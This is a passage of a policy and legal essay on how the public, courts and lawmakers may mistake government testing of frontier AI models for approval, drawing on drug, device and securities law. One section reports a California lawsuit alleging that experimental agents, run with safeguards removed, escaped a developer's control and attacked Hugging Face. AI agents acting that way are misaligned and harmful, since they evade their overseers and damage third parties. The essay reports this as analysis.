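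These results suggest that people can use a reason for doubt more easily than a bare denial. A patient who reads "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs" has something to act on, whereas one who reads "not evaluated by the FDA" has to work out why that matters. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanation did not mention the FDA's role, so it could improve choices without correcting what people believe about the law. That would be enough for a patient choosing a heartburn drug, but not for a voter deciding whom to blame for an accident.

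The explanations may have worked better than the supplement notice because trial participants read a sentence or two on a screen and then answered questions about it, while shoppers have to find the notice on the side of a bottle. A good explanation in small type might do no better than the notice. Even in the trial, 47% of people who had read about the uncertainties of new drugs chose the new one.

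### Do these findings apply to AI models?

Some of the confusion over supplements may not carry over to AI models. Supplements look like medicines and are sold near them, so people assume the same rules apply. AI models aren't sold beside a similar product that needs approval, and CAISI is much less familiar than the FDA. The share of people who wrongly think the government must approve a frontier model could be well below 45%.

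Wording may matter more for a new model, though, because people have less to compare it with. In the fish oil experiment, labels made no statistically significant difference to people who already took fish oil. Assadourian and colleagues then tested an invented supplement called Viadin H on another 2,164 adults. About 40% thought it would lower the risk of a heart attack when the label mentioned the heart, compared with just over 20% when it mentioned the brain or cognition. These participants knew only what the label said about Viadin H, and many customers will be in nearly the same position when a developer announces Model M.

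Many readers of AI evaluations are professionals. A hospital buying M can ask the developer for the test report and have a lawyer check what CAISI was allowed to do, while few people buying fish oil would make similar checks. But the doctors who misjudged FDA approval were also professionals, and they didn't know what the agency had compared even though they prescribed approved drugs every day. A survey about supplement advertisements also suggests that knowledge makes such mistakes less common but doesn't eliminate them. *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements* found that 28.2% of respondents who knew a lot about supplements thought that at least one advert showed proof from clinical trials, compared with 53.9% of those who knew little.

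Most people who hear of a government test will hear of it through the news, so journalists have an outsized influence. Several outlets called the launch of GPT-5.6 an approval, although officials said they had given none. Wackowski and colleagues' results are weak evidence that such reports matter more than advertising, since the news item was the only message that lowered adult smokers' ratings of harm. That result was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Still, it would make sense for people to trust a newspaper more than a company praising its own product.

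For officials, a mistake about legal status could be the most serious of the three. A customer who wrongly believes that CAISI can already stop a dangerous model may only buy the wrong product, but a legislator who believes it has little reason to vote for a bill that would let the commerce secretary stop one.

M differs from a drug most in who gets hurt. A patient who overrates a heartburn pill mostly risks her own health, so a good explanation protects her. If M helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used M or read anything about it. A hospital could fully understand CAISI's findings and still buy M, because it gets the benefit and bears almost none of the risk. Clear notices would still help insurers, voters and investors pressure the developer, but they cannot protect the public as directly as a warning on a medicine protects the patient.

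### What the AI polls measure

American polls on AI in 2026 have mostly asked what people want from the law. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, 65% preferred requiring companies to submit advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary testing. The question did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly, so the answers cannot settle what people think a review is.

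That description would fit both a full approval law and OpenAI's blueprint, under which the developer could release M after an alarming finding. Another question in the same survey compared the proposed review to the way "new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market", and 68% chose that option. Since the FDA can refuse a drug, some respondents were probably picturing a veto. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the results as support for "binding oversight", but a politician could cite the 65% figure to support a law that requires very little of the developer.

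Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is more useful because it asked about review and blocking separately. Of 1,690 adults surveyed, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one, so at least 69% supported both. Review without a veto would therefore give most Americans less than they want, and a company or politician has some reason to let them think that it includes the power to block a release.

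Other polls give indirect evidence of what people believe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who believed that officials approved every model would probably not say this. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group had this doubt about government policy. People this sceptical may find "tested by the government" less reassuring than FDA authorisation was to the young people in Maryland, most of whom trusted the FDA.

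Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% of 1,002 registered voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation and 51% wanted the same of the federal government. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some voters must have chosen both. In general, voters do not seem to think that giving officials a role relieves companies of responsibility, but they might think differently about a particular model that officials had tested and that later did harm.

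### An experiment that would settle it

A randomised experiment could measure all three mistakes at once. Each participant would read the same short description of Model M, with one of six endings.

| Version | What participants read about the government |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing |
| Test only | The government tested M before release. |
| Denial | The government tested M before release. Testing is not approval. |
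| Explanation | The government tested M but had no power to stop its release. The developer decided that M was safe enough. |
| Finding | The same explanation, and the tests showed that M can help a novice past one critical step towards a biological weapon. |
| Approval | M could not lawfully go on sale without the government's permission, and the government gave it. |

The researchers would then ask participants whether the developer could lawfully have released M if the testers had objected, and how likely M was to cause serious harm. They would also describe an attack in which someone had used M, and ask who had decided to release M and how much blame each party deserved. Finally, participants would choose between M and an untested rival for their own employer, because people's opinions of a product do not always affect what they do.

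If people who read only about the test answered like those who read about a real approval, they would be confusing the two. The version that doesn't mention the government is just as important, because some people may already assume that every AI model needs permission, in which case the announcement of a test would not have caused the mistake.

The researchers could judge the denial and the explanation by a standard from FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, which treats a disclaimer as effective only if people rate the evidence significantly lower with it than without it. For AI, the notice should also not make people think M is more dangerous than a rival nobody has tested, because that would give developers a reason to avoid testing.

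Assadourian and colleagues calculated that they needed 388 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Six groups of that size would require 2,328 participants, which is affordable for an online survey of the public. Half of each group could see the notice in small print at the bottom of a long page, to test whether the wording or the placement mattered more, but this would double the sample.

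Finding enough hospital buyers or legislative staff would be harder, so the researchers might give them only the test, the denial and the explanation. Each journalist could get the developer's press release with one of the three notices and have 15 minutes to write a headline. The researchers would then count how many headlines contained "approved" or "cleared".

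## Who answers in court when a reviewed product causes harm?

When a reviewed product causes harm, the company that made it usually answers in court. In the United States, an official review can help the company's defence, but it blocks a victim's lawsuit only if the law gives it that effect. Premarket approval of a medical device often blocks lawsuits, but 510(k) clearance does not. Victims can rarely sue the government for a careless review, so they may have nobody to sue when approval protects the manufacturer.

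### A pacemaker lead and a balloon catheter

Two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic set the rule for medical devices. Both depended on a clause in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 that bars states from imposing on a device any safety "requirement" that differs from, or adds to, the federal ones. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law in this way. A lawsuit can have the same effect as a state regulation, because a company that loses a case over an unsafe design has good reason to change it.

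Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, probably because of a defect in its lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. She needed emergency surgery and sued Medtronic under Florida law. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 through its 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to older ones, and Medtronic argued that this clearance amounted to a federal design requirement that barred her suit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The FDA had compared the lead with an older product but had never formally reviewed its design for safety, so it had not required any particular design. Congress had created the 510(k) route to let new companies compete on equal terms with those already selling devices in 1976, and patients could already sue those older companies over negligent design.

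The Court also noted that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned the company not to give the impression of official approval. Yet earlier in the opinion, the Court wrote that most new devices were "approved for the market" through 510(k).

Charles Riegel's case went the other way. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The label also advised against using it in patients with his condition. The catheter had premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this barred his claims about its design and labelling. The FDA had found that particular form of the catheter reasonably safe and effective, and Medtronic could not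 make a change affecting safety without the agency's permission. A New York jury that found the design unsafe would therefore have been adding to a federal requirement.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also argued that juries are poorly equipped to second-guess the FDA. The agency weighs the lives a device saves against the injuries it causes, but a jury sees "only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited are not in court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to give patients more protection, and found it hard to believe that it had meant to take away their right to compensation without saying so. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had described approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, since even a thorough review can miss a danger.

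Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke a federal rule, for instance by departing from the approved design. These suits are allowed because the state requirement matches the federal one. The ruling also covers only the small share of devices that go through premarket approval, though they include some of the riskiest.

The result in *Riegel* depended on the 1976 clause as well as on approval, and that clause applies only to devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court let a musician keep her damages from a drug company after an injection of its anti-nausea drug caused her to lose an arm, even though the FDA had approved both the drug and its warning label. Approval of a drug does not automatically bar such claims, though federal law can still override state law, for example when a company cannot obey both. A future AI law could therefore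 require approval for frontier models and either leave developers fully exposed to lawsuits or protect them from most claims, depending on a sentence or two about state requirements.

### Should the jury hear about the review?

A manufacturer that cannot block a lawsuit may still want to tell the jury about the FDA's review. Judges have disagreed about whether to allow this, and their main concern is that jurors will confuse clearance with a finding of safety.

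In 2009, Donna Cisson received a pelvic mesh implant made by C. R. Bard and suffered lasting pain. Her case produced the first verdict in the litigation over such implants, which grew to more than 70,000 cases against several manufacturers. The trial judge did not let Bard mention that the implant had gone through the FDA's 510(k) process, and in 2013 the jury awarded Cisson $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages. Bard appealed, arguing that its compliance with the process showed it had acted reasonably.

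In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc.* (2016), the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of evidence that the FDA had cleared the implant. It relied on Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Bard planned to call the review "thorough" and "robust" and to present clearance as a safety decision. Cisson's lawyers would have replied that this wildly exaggerated the process and that Bard had not told the FDA everything it should have. Jurors might have spent days on a "mini-trial" about the FDA and come away thinking that compliance proved the implant safe. The judges accepted that clearance might be evidence of safety, but not very specific evidence.

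They also noted that the evidence could hurt a manufacturer. A company that uses 510(k) has chosen the lighter procedure, and a trial court in Missouri had treated that choice as a possible reason for punitive damages. The same court of appeals, the Fourth Circuit, upheld a similar exclusion in *Huskey v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2017), another pelvic mesh case.

Manufacturers have a reasonable counterargument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a product liability association urged the court to reverse the ruling, according to the Chamber's *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016). Yeary (2016), on a drug and device law blog, complained that the judges had ignored changes to the 510(k) process since *Lohr*. The FDA cleared Lohr's lead in 1982, eight years before Congress tightened the test of equivalence, so a jury can now learn somewhat more from clearance than it could then. But the older device used for comparison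 may still never have had a full safety review.

In 2018 a federal judge in Arizona let Bard tell a jury about 510(k) in a case over its blood-clot filter. Georgia law governed the case, as it had Cisson's. The judge reasoned that much of the evidence came from the FDA, and that jurors who heard nothing about the agency's role would guess at it. But Bard could not say that the FDA had "approved" the filter or found it "safe and effective". Patients' lawyers later complained that the evidence still gave the impression that the FDA had found the filter safe.

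Another federal judge tried the same compromise in a 2021 trial over hernia mesh and found it hard to enforce. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Motions in Limine Order No. 15* (2021), he told jurors that clearance did not mean the FDA vouched for the device, and barred experts from explaining the legal meaning of the clearance process. Witnesses repeatedly went beyond these limits. One expert said the FDA clears a device for uses with scientific evidence of "a reasonable degree of safety and effectiveness", and the judge had to remind the jury that clearance was "an authorization" but not a decision that the product was safe and effective.

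In the next hernia case, the judge kept the 510(k) evidence out. The FDA had cleared the small and medium versions of that patch, but Bard had decided that the large version did not need a new submission. The judge still let Bard show that the patch was lawfully on the market, and let the patient's lawyers argue that Bard should have gone back to the FDA. An AI developer could easily face the same problem if CAISI tested one version of Model M and the developer gave the model new tools a month later.

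Verdicts do not show which approach misleads jurors less. The Arizona jury awarded the patient about $3.6 million after hearing the evidence, while Bard won the first Ohio trial. The better rule probably depends on what the reviewer did. A jury should hear about a government test that measured the danger that later caused the harm, and the judge should explain that the testers could not have stopped the release. The judge has good reason to exclude a test that measured something else.

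### Compliance is evidence, and seldom a complete defence

Under the general rule in section 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of state law, a jury may consider a manufacturer's compliance with safety regulations but may still find the product defective. Regulations usually set a minimum, and the manufacturer often knows about a danger before the agency does. Breaking a safety regulation, however, makes the product defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce.

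Under an exception in the Restatement's commentary, a court may treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the exact design or warning in dispute, and came out of a full and expert process. A government test of a frontier model would usually be recent, but it might not address the safeguard that failed, and measuring a model's capabilities does not set a standard for what it is allowed to do. It would also be hard to show that the federal framework of August 2026, which is unpublished, came out of a full process.

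Some states give manufacturers more protection. In Texas, a company is presumed not liable if its product needed federal approval and received it after full consideration of the product's risks and benefits. The victim can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the company withheld relevant information from the agency. A developer whose model went through review without a veto could not use this rule, because no agency would have approved the model.

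Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework already carry some legal weight, since courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak safeguards simply by showing that its competitors had the same ones, or that all of them had sent their models to the same government testers.

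### Can victims sue the reviewer?

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve official discretion. Two Supreme Court cases show how far that exception applies to safety reviews.

In 1973 a fire broke out in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 flown by the Brazilian airline Varig, and most of the people on board died. The airline and the victims' families sued the US government, arguing that officials should not have certified the aircraft because the rules required a waste bin that could contain a fire, and this one could not. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected the claims. It held that the aviation agency had chosen to check only a sample of manufacturers' work, and that courts should not second-guess such policy decisions about how to use a limited number of inspectors. The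 Court said the manufacturer had the main responsibility for meeting the rules.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows the limit of officials' discretion. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required, and had later released a batch that did not meet the standards. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific instruction. The family still had to prove that officials had ignored one.

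Under the two rulings, if Congress tells CAISI to test frontier models as it sees fit, a victim will probably lose a claim that the tests were careless. If Congress instead lists tests that CAISI must complete before it reports, an official who skips one may expose the government to a lawsuit. Clear duties make a review more reliable, but the risk of lawsuits gives the agency a reason to ask Congress for vague ones.

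A victim of an attack using M would also have to show that a better test would have changed the developer's mind, because CAISI could not have stopped the release. If officials had approved M, she could make the simpler argument that it would have stayed off the market had they followed the rules.

A hospital that bought M because it trusted a careless CAISI report would face another legal bar, because the Act excludes claims of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house after relying on a federal appraisal that missed serious defects, and the Supreme Court held that they could not recover the excess. Private reviewers have no such general immunity, though the limited duties of certifiers in *Schmitt* suggest that suing them can also be difficult.

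### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a hobbyist who publishes a model's weights may have no liability under the directive, while a company that charges for access can be liable.

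Under Article 11 of the directive, compliance with legal requirements is a defence only if the manufacturer proves that the compliance caused the defect. The defence would apply if a law required M's developer to build in a feature and that feature caused the injury. A developer that obeyed every rule but whose filter still failed could not use it, because no law had required the filter to be weak. The AI Act mostly leaves developers to choose their own safeguards, so complying with it will rarely cause a defect.

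A favourable review does not create a defence either. A developer's closest option is the rule that excuses defects nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which member states may restrict. A UK AISI test that found no defect might support that argument, but only weakly, because testers with a few weeks of access can miss a flaw that could have been found with existing scientific knowledge.

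An authority's action against a product can help the victim in court more than the lack of such action helps the developer. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. If the European Commission had asked for M to be withdrawn under Article 93 of the AI Act, the victim could cite that request. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if the company refused a court order to disclose evidence. It is not yet clear which of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk courts will treat as safety requirements of this kind.

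The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital whose network an attacker shut down would need another legal basis. The EU has no special law on fault-based AI liability to fill such gaps, because the Commission abandoned its proposal for one in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues mention.

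### From a clean test to a safe harbour

Under current American law, a developer whose model did well in a government test could offer the result as evidence that it took reasonable care. The result could also help it resist punitive damages, since sending a model to outside experts is evidence against indifference to danger. But claiming that the model "passed" could backfire if CAISI had reported scores without setting a pass mark, because the victim's lawyer could point out that the developer itself had decided the scores were good enough.

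A bad result is stronger evidence, because it proves the developer knew of the danger. This gives companies a reason to prefer short tests and vague reports, or to avoid voluntary testing. Safe harbours are partly meant to solve that problem by rewarding companies that let outsiders examine their work.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI developers and models against safety standards. Under an early version, a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

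A safe harbour of this kind would be unusual because the public would lose some of its right to sue, yet no official would have the power to refuse approval. The FDA's premarket approval protects device manufacturers from many lawsuits, but the agency must first find the device reasonably safe, and it can refuse. Under SB 813 as first drafted, a private body that the developer could choose and pay would have made the finding, and an uncertified developer could still have released its model. Supporters could answer that certification would at least make more companies accept outside scrutiny, and that the attorney general could remove a lax certifier.

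Kierans and colleagues suggest a different reward, a cap on liability for developers that a federal body has certified. They model this on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Suppose an attack using M causes $2 billion in damage and a court would otherwise hold the developer fully responsible. Victims would recover a quarter of their losses from the developer under a $500 million cap, but nothing from it if certification were a complete defence. A cap also leaves a certified developer with a reason to keep improving its safeguards, at least until the likely damage far exceeds the cap.

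### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face will test these questions for models that had not been released. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

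In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it sells but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. Doing so can be reasonable, since testers need to see what a model can do without restraints. But the state argues that OpenAI then needed a secure place to run the tests, and used one it should have known was "flawed and exploitable".

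A review of the release decision, even with a veto, would not have prevented this harm, because it happened before any release. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which affects a community or many people at once. Neither claim depends on whether a product was defective. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

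In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew how its models could behave. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", but it did so afterwards, so the remark is weak evidence of what the company could have foreseen in July. OpenAI had also told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing. If a company's internal knowledge can support a case like this, a government tester's written warning could do so even more easily.

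The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A developer that cited government testing to answer public concern could face a similar claim if the testers had never examined the activity that went wrong.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. This is not a negligence case, where the first argument would be weak for the same reason that the tugboat's owners could not rely on what other tugs did. No court has ruled on either claim. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had brought a similar case against five developers,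 including OpenAI, under the same competition statute, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### One attack under three regimes

Suppose the developer releases M on 1 April, and in June someone uses it to make a toxin that puts 40 people in hospital. One of them sues the developer in an American state that follows the Restatement. She argues that M should have had a filter, already used in a rival model, that would have blocked the attacker's questions. Whatever the regime, she must persuade the court that the law of negligence or product liability covers an AI model, and that the attacker's crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility. Assume she can, and that nobody noticed the weakness before the release.

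| | What could the developer argue? | What could the victim argue? | Could she sue the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Its own tests found no such danger | A reasonable developer would have tested more or added the filter | No; officials never examined M |
| Review without a veto | Government testers found nothing either, if the judge lets the jury hear it | The testers did not decide that M was safe enough | Probably not, unless they skipped a required step; even then, the developer might have released M anyway |
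| Approval, with no pre-emption clause | A public authority found M safe enough | Approval is evidence but does not settle the matter | Probably not, unless officials broke a specific rule |
| Approval, with a clause like the one for devices | Federal law bars the claim | The developer departed from the approved version or broke another federal rule | Probably not, unless officials broke a specific rule |

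In the last row she may recover nothing, even if the filter would have been cheap and obvious. Arguing that the developer misled the agency might not save her case. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue under state law over a company's alleged fraud on the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job.

Now suppose the government's testers find the weakness on 20 March but cannot veto the release, and the developer releases M anyway. If the victim can obtain the testers' report, she can show that the developer had a written warning 12 days before the release. That makes her case much stronger, and she might win punitive damages.

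## What legal wording keeps review distinct from approval?

American securities law is the fullest model of review without approval. A regulator may examine a company's documents before the company sells shares to the public, but telling buyers that the regulator has approved the shares is illegal, and named people can be held liable if the documents mislead investors. A frontier AI statute could copy much of this, but it would also need an emergency power, because securities law protects buyers who can read a warning and decide not to buy, whereas a dangerous model may hurt people who never chose to use it.

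### How a company sells shares without approval

Anthropic's share offering is an example. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. A registration statement describes a company's business, finances and risks, and the part that goes to investors is called the prospectus. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October. In a notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said that nobody may sell the shares until the statement takes effect, a rule set by section 5 of U.S. Congress' *Securities Act of 1933* (2023).

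SEC staff choose which filings to examine and how closely. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they may read the whole filing, check only the accounts, or look at a single issue. The company responds to their comments by explaining itself or changing the filing. If it disagrees, it can ask more senior staff to reconsider, without any formal procedure. The staff do not evaluate the merits of the investment, and the company and the others who prepared the filing remain responsible for its accuracy. According to an archived SEC page, the comments are staff positions on one filing, not the Commission's official view.

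The statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, unless the SEC sets an earlier date. An amendment normally restarts the 20-day period. If the document is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, the SEC can issue an order preventing it from taking effect until the company corrects it. If the SEC finds a false statement or a misleading omission at any time, even after sales begin, it can issue a stop order. The company gets notice and a hearing first, and it can challenge either order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

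Both orders concern defects in disclosure. If a company fully and truthfully disclosed that it would probably fail and that its founders intended to pay themselves most of the money, the SEC would have no ground for a stop order. Some American states used to go further and judge the investment itself. In 1980, Massachusetts officials barred the sale of Apple's first public shares there because they thought the shares were too risky. An AI law modelled on the federal rule would let officials stop Model M if its developer hid an alarming test result, but not if the developer reported the result honestly in the safety case.

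A rule for smaller companies in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) also required a notice to investors on the cover of the prospectus, stating that neither the SEC nor any state commission had "approved or disapproved" the securities and that any claim to the contrary was a crime. The Illinois General Assembly's *Statement Required in Prospectuses* prescribes a similar notice in bold capitals. The words "or disapproved" are useful because a reader might otherwise count the lack of approval against the securities.

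Section 23 of the Securities Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations*, contains the ban behind the notice. A registration statement may be on file and in effect, with no stop order against it, but none of this means that the SEC has found it accurate or has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" the security. Telling a prospective buyer otherwise is unlawful, and anyone who does so wilfully faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

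### The people who sign

Section 23 establishes that the SEC has not vouched for the shares, while other sections identify those who have. The company, its chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of its board must sign the registration statement. Any accountant or other expert named as having prepared or certified part of it must consent in writing.

Under section 11, if the registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, buyers can sue everyone who signed it, every director, the banks that underwrote the offering, and the experts for their own parts. Every defendant except the company can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. The standard of reasonableness is the care that a prudent person would take with their own property. Section 14 voids any waiver of these rights.

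A director faces a lower standard for material taken from an expert or an official document, and needs only to have had no reasonable ground to doubt it. Copying this rule into an AI law would be a mistake, though it makes sense for a table of official statistics. If M's developer quoted a CAISI test that found no sign of a danger, its directors could stop asking questions about that danger, and the review would have reduced their responsibility.

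The protection also covers only investors. If Anthropic's registration statement materially misdescribed the safety of its models, people who bought the shares could sue its directors for losses on those shares. Someone injured by one of the models would have to sue under another law.

### Companies wait anyway

The Securities Act lets a company start selling shares 20 days after it files a registration statement if the SEC does not respond. Most companies give up that right by adding a "delaying amendment", a paragraph that postpones the effective date, and then wait for the SEC's staff to declare the statement effective. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has this paragraph on its cover. In June the company had said it would have the option to go public "after the SEC completes its review", although the Act does not make a completed review a condition of sale.

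During the government shutdown of October 2025, no SEC staff were available to declare registration statements effective, according to Davis Polk's *New SEC guidance facilitates IPOs during shutdown* (2025). That left companies with the automatic route, which the paper describes as "little-used". On 9 October the SEC made that route easier. According to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025), companies no longer had to file a final price and then wait another 20 days.

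Navan, which makes software for business travel and expenses, took this route. It raised $923.1 million and began trading on 30 October, according to *How Navan’s IPO Stayed the Course* (2025) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. Other companies, including the chipmaker Cerebras, preferred to wait rather than risk the SEC finding faults later, Goswami (2025) reported in *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public*. The SEC's absence did not shield Navan legally or reduce its duties. Winston & Strawn noted in *Back in Business* that the usual rules on liability and fraud applied to statements that took effect this way.

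The statutory wording therefore worked as law, because Navan could sell its shares without any official's agreement. It was less effective at stopping people from describing the SEC's review as approval. Even specialist business reporters still did so after Section 23 had been in force for 92 years. Goswami wrote that no large company had dared to list without a "final all-clear" and that companies had to keep to terms the SEC had "approved". IFR's *Navan to seek automatic IPO effectiveness* (2025) described a listing without the SEC's "explicit approval".

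An AI developer might wait for officials in the same way, even if the law let it proceed. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, when officials had only made a request.

### Mergers, devices, tobacco and cars

Under the U.S. Code, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and normally wait 30 days before completing it. If officials ask for more information, the wait can run for up to 30 days after the companies supply it. Only a court can extend it further, and officials who want to block the merger have to sue.

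If the agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead, but under section 18a(i) their inaction "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" later. The FTC examined Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and did not challenge it, then sued in 2020 to undo it. The company, now called Meta, complained that no sale would ever be final. It won the case in November 2025, but only because the judge found that the FTC had not proved Meta held a monopoly. The clause keeps inaction from legally counting as approval, but it leaves companies with lasting uncertainty and doesn't stop customers from believing a merger was approved.

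Two later securities laws have broader wording than section 23. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, quoted in OpenJurist's *Unlawful representations*, no "action or failure to act" by the authorities counts as approval. The law on bond contracts, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations*, forbids sellers to "represent or imply in any manner whatsoever" that such action or inaction is approval. Both are better models for AI because section 23 lists particular events, such as a filing, and a developer could claim approval based on something not on the list, such as a friendly email from a tester.

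The device rule in the Code of Federal Regulations goes further by banning even the impression of approval. A true statement can create a false impression, so accurate wording alone is not a defense. A companion rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, covers companies that have only registered a factory. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) describes FDA warning letters to companies that broke these rules and advises firms to check all the language on their websites. A warning letter takes few resources to send, which may matter more to a small agency than a severe penalty it seldom uses.

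Congress wrote the most detailed ban for tobacco in 2009. Section 301(tt) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars statements to consumers that convey, or would mislead them into believing, any of four things:

- The FDA has approved the product.
- The FDA considers it safe for consumers.
- The FDA endorses it for consumers.
- The product is safe or less harmful because the FDA regulates or inspects it, or because it complies with FDA requirements.

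The last item is the most relevant to AI. A developer could avoid the word "approved" and still tell a hospital that M is safer because the government tests it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach by letting the transport secretary reserve marketing terms for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. "Self-driving" itself is an obvious candidate. A separate offence covers business communications likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. An AI law without approvals could not reserve "government-approved" for any model, but it could reserve "government-evaluated" for models whose testers had finished and published their work. A developer that released a model after a missed testing deadline could not use the phrase.

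### How far can a ban on claims go?

The US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits all these bans. Tobacco companies challenged the last of the four tobacco prohibitions, and in 2010 a federal judge in Kentucky struck it down, concerned that it could reach speech other than advertising. In *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012), the Sixth Circuit reversed that part of the decision, reading the ban as limited to commercial speech. Courts let governments prohibit misleading advertising outright, but to restrict truthful advertising, a government must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

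A ban on calling M "government-approved" in a sales brochure would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. Extending the ban to newspapers would not, so the law cannot keep the phrase out of the headlines that most people see. If a chief executive writes a newspaper article about AI regulation and mentions that officials tested M, the article is partly advertising and partly politics, and a careful legislature would not restrict it.

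True statements are also difficult to restrict. "CAISI tested M for three weeks before release" may mislead many readers, but the government would need evidence that it does. The government had an easier case against the tobacco companies because they had a long record of deceiving the public about their products. AI developers have no comparable record on this point, and nobody has yet run an experiment to show how customers interpret a government test.

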